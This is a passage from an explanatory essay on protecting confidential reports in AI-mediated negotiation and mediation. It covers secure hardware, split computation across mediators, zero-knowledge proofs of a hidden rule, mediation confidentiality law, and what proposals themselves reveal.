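Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on the hardware could undermine secrecy, and recommend similar extra checks. They also urge governments to consider incentives for wider use of secure hardware. Some of them worked in crypto and AI businesses that might profit from that wider use; their affiliations included Pantera Capital, Flashbots, Teleport and Nous Research.

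Even sound hardware helps only if the parties rely on it, and some AI agents disclosed less after a security check passed. Bottazzi and Park point out that researchers can't score how much an agent discloses in a real sealed negotiation, because nobody outside can see its replies.

### Splitting the reports between mediators

A mediation service can also hide reports without a special chip. Suppose the buyer wants to report 100. It picks a random number below 1,000, say 734, and sends that to one server and 366 to another. The two add up to 1,100, and dropping the thousands leaves 100, but either number alone is random. The seller splits its report of 60 into 215 and 845 in the same way.

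The first server adds the numbers it received and gets 949. The second gets 1,211, or 211 without the thousands. Adding 949 and 211 gives 1,160, or 160 without the thousands, and half of that is 80. The servers have found the midpoint although neither has seen a report. To apply the whole midpoint rule, they would also have to check that the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's, which takes more complicated steps.

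*Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi, 2025) builds a negotiation of this kind with three mediators. Two hold the split reports, which state how much each party values each issue. The third suggests changes to a draft agreement, one issue at a time. The first two then work out from the split reports, without joining them, whether a change raises the parties' total value. They keep the change if it does, and sometimes keep a worse one so that the search doesn't get stuck.

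An earlier protocol by Fujita, Ito and Klein also hid the parties' values, but it showed everyone each draft. A party could therefore infer the others' preferences from which changes were kept. The new protocol reveals only the final agreement and its total value.

With 17 parties, this extra secrecy increased the time for a negotiation from 11 minutes to nearly three hours, and the communication from 71 gigabytes to 2.3 terabytes. With two parties, the steps that Sakuma and colleagues timed took about a minute. They ran everything on one laptop, so these times exclude network delays. Their parties also stated their preferences as simple scores for yes-or-no issues. A mediator that interviews people in ordinary language would have to run a language model on split data, which takes much more computation.

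If the two mediators that hold the reports collude, they can recover everything, just as anyone with both 734 and 366 can recover the buyer's 100. The protocol forbids them to communicate and assumes that they follow its rules, even if they are curious. It would therefore give a party little protection if one company ran both mediators. Two independent firms that would each lose a lot from exposure would be safer.

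With only two parties, the final announcement reveals a lot about each party's values even if nobody colludes. In the earlier example with issues X and Y, A receives X, which it values at 80, and learns that the deal's total value is 160. A can then work out that B values Y at 80 and, since each party's values add up to 100, X at 20. Leaving out the total would prevent this calculation, although the agreement would still show which issue each side got.

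### Proving that a hidden rule was followed

Canetti and colleagues address a different secret, the mediator's rule. Publishing the rule helps parties decide whether to be honest, but it also helps them work backwards from a proposal to the reports behind it. The rule can also reveal its designer's private information. For example, if buyers' valuations are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a seller with a cost of 60 earns most by posting a price of 80. A buyer who knows how the seller chose the price can infer the cost.

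Their method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. First, the designer publishes a coded message that fixes the rule without disclosing it, along with a proof that honesty is in each participant's interest. The participants then submit their reports, and the designer announces the outcome and proves that it follows from that rule. Like the encryption that protects a website, these guarantees hold unless someone has enormous computing power or is extraordinarily lucky.

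The method also works for rules that use chance, where reputation can't easily keep a mediator honest. If the dispute game used it, the mediator would have to prove that it had drawn each proposal with the promised probabilities.

The method doesn't make the reports confidential, however. Participants send them to the designer, and anyone checking the outcome uses all the messages, including the reports. A mediator with two parties' confidences would need to combine the method with something that hides the reports, such as split computation. Canetti and colleagues also note that an outcome alone can reveal a lot about the rule behind it. A mediator that applies one hidden rule to thousands of cases might not keep the rule hidden for long.

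### What law and contract protect

Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion propose three levels of disclosure for commercial contracts. At the first, a party reveals information only to the AI, which may use it solely to design the contract. At the second, the other side receives the information once the parties have executed the contract. The third is ordinary disclosure before the deal, kept for cases where it is necessary. They argue that the law should encourage companies to use AI intermediaries instead of requiring them to disclose directly to each other.

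The levels suit different kinds of information. A buyer's maximum price belongs at the first level, since the seller never needs to know it. A fault in a machine might fit the second. If the seller has to hand over the inspection report after the sale, the buyer can compare it with the contract's terms and claim damages for a lie. This threat should encourage honesty, because the report reveals the facts and not just what the seller said about them.

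The second level is also a leak that is certain to happen after the deal. If a weak party in the dispute game expected its admission to come out after a settlement, and expected to lose 2% of the prize in later disputes as a result, it would need stronger reasons to be honest. The best honest rule would then keep the peace 82.5% of the time instead of 87.5%.

Existing mediation law mostly controls what a court may hear. In the United States, the Uniform Mediation Act of 2001, a model law that about a dozen states have adopted, lets a party refuse to disclose what people said in a mediation, and prevent others from disclosing it, in court cases, arbitrations and similar proceedings. Outside those proceedings, the Act largely leaves confidentiality to the parties' agreement and to other laws. Section 1119 of California's Evidence Code goes further, keeping statements made in mediation out of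 evidence and discovery and requiring participants' communications to remain confidential. In the European Union, Article 7 of the 2008 Mediation Directive generally protects mediators from having to testify about a mediation, with exceptions for overriding public policy and for enforcing the settlement.

If a defendant tells the mediator that it expects to lose, these rules prevent the plaintiff from quoting the admission at trial. But the plaintiff can still refuse a low offer because of the admission. Showing a document to a mediator also doesn't make it privileged, so a plaintiff who learns in mediation that damaging accounts exist can still ask for them through ordinary discovery.

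It is also unclear how far such laws cover an AI mediator. The Uniform Mediation Act defines a mediator as an "individual" who conducts a mediation, and California's code refers to a "neutral person". A court might decide that a private chat with software falls outside these definitions, especially if no human mediator takes part. Parties could sign a confidentiality agreement instead, but that doesn't necessarily prevent a court from ordering the provider to hand over its records.

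A contract also has to deter leaks that are hard to detect. If an employee could sell a buyer's ceiling for 5 and had a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be at least 500. If the seller instead works out the ceiling from the proposal, there is nothing to penalise, because nobody has broken a promise.

### The proposal still gets out

Even if all of these protections worked perfectly, a seller who saw a midpoint price of 80 could still double it and subtract its own 60 to get the buyer's 100. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a similar problem for purchasing agents, whose messages can weaken a company's position by hinting at low stock or a tight deadline. The company can't solve this by restricting access to data, because the agent needs the data to negotiate. The paper recommends checking every outgoing message against rules about who may learn what. This could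 catch a careless sentence, but blocking a price because it reveals too much would itself reveal information, as the database program's refusal to name the largest number did.

Protecting the reports can still help, depending on the mediator's rule. In the dispute game, the best rule already takes into account what its proposals reveal. If secure technology cut λ from 0.2 to zero, and the parties believed it, the chance of peace would rise from 81.4% to 87.5%. In the example with issues X and Y, by contrast, the proposal itself gives both parties a reason to hide their priorities, however secure the mediator's files are. Secure technology protects a rule that obfuscates or randomises its proposals, but the mediator still needs such a rule.

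The parties can also commit to the deal before either can act on the inference. In the sealed negotiation, the program completes the deal as soon as both agents accept. If the parties in the two-issue example instructed their agents in advance to accept the mediator's proposal, neither could demand more after seeing it. An honest party would then get 80 whatever the other did. A party that hid its priorities would get 80 against an honest opponent and 50 against one that also hid them, so it would have no reason to hide them.

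Under this arrangement, the parties give up the right to refuse a proposal after seeing it, and that right is part of what makes mediation voluntary. They also have to be willing to enter. In the dispute game, a strong party expects no more from the best rule than from fighting, so it would stay out if it expected even a few weak parties to lie. A binding midpoint price would still give the buyer a reason to understate what it is willing to pay.

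A contract could achieve something similar by letting each side accept or refuse a proposal but not make a new demand. The haggling experiment by Erdogan and colleagues gives some support for this, since knowing the buyer's limit rarely helped sellers who couldn't make an offer. But if the seller refuses 80 and the buyer would rather pay 99 than lose the machine, both may want to waive the clause. The clause would hold only if someone else enforced it, or if the parties had handed the decision to software they couldn't override.

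The protections also differ in when they work. The following table covers only leaks of the reports themselves, not what the parties can infer from the result.

| Protection | Before the parties accept | After talks fail | After a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed hardware | Hides reports unless someone breaks in | Deletes them | Releases the agreement without a transcript |
| Split reports | Hides them unless the mediators holding them collude | Hides them as long as the parts stay separate | Hides them, but announcing the total can expose them |
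| Proof about a hidden rule | Doesn't hide reports from the mediator | Doesn't hide them | Doesn't hide them |
| Mediation law | Rarely acts in time | Keeps statements out of court | Keeps statements out of court, but may not stop later trading partners from using them |
| Disclosure on execution | Withholds them from the other side | Withholds them from the other side | Reveals them deliberately |

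Some information gets out before either party has reported anything. Schlegel and Sun give the example of an oil company that offers to buy a house. The offer itself suggests that there is oil underneath. Similarly, a company that asks for mediation may reveal that it is willing to settle, even if the mediator deletes everything the company says. Parties could avoid this by agreeing, before any dispute arises, to mediate all of them, so that a request for mediation would reveal little about a particular case.
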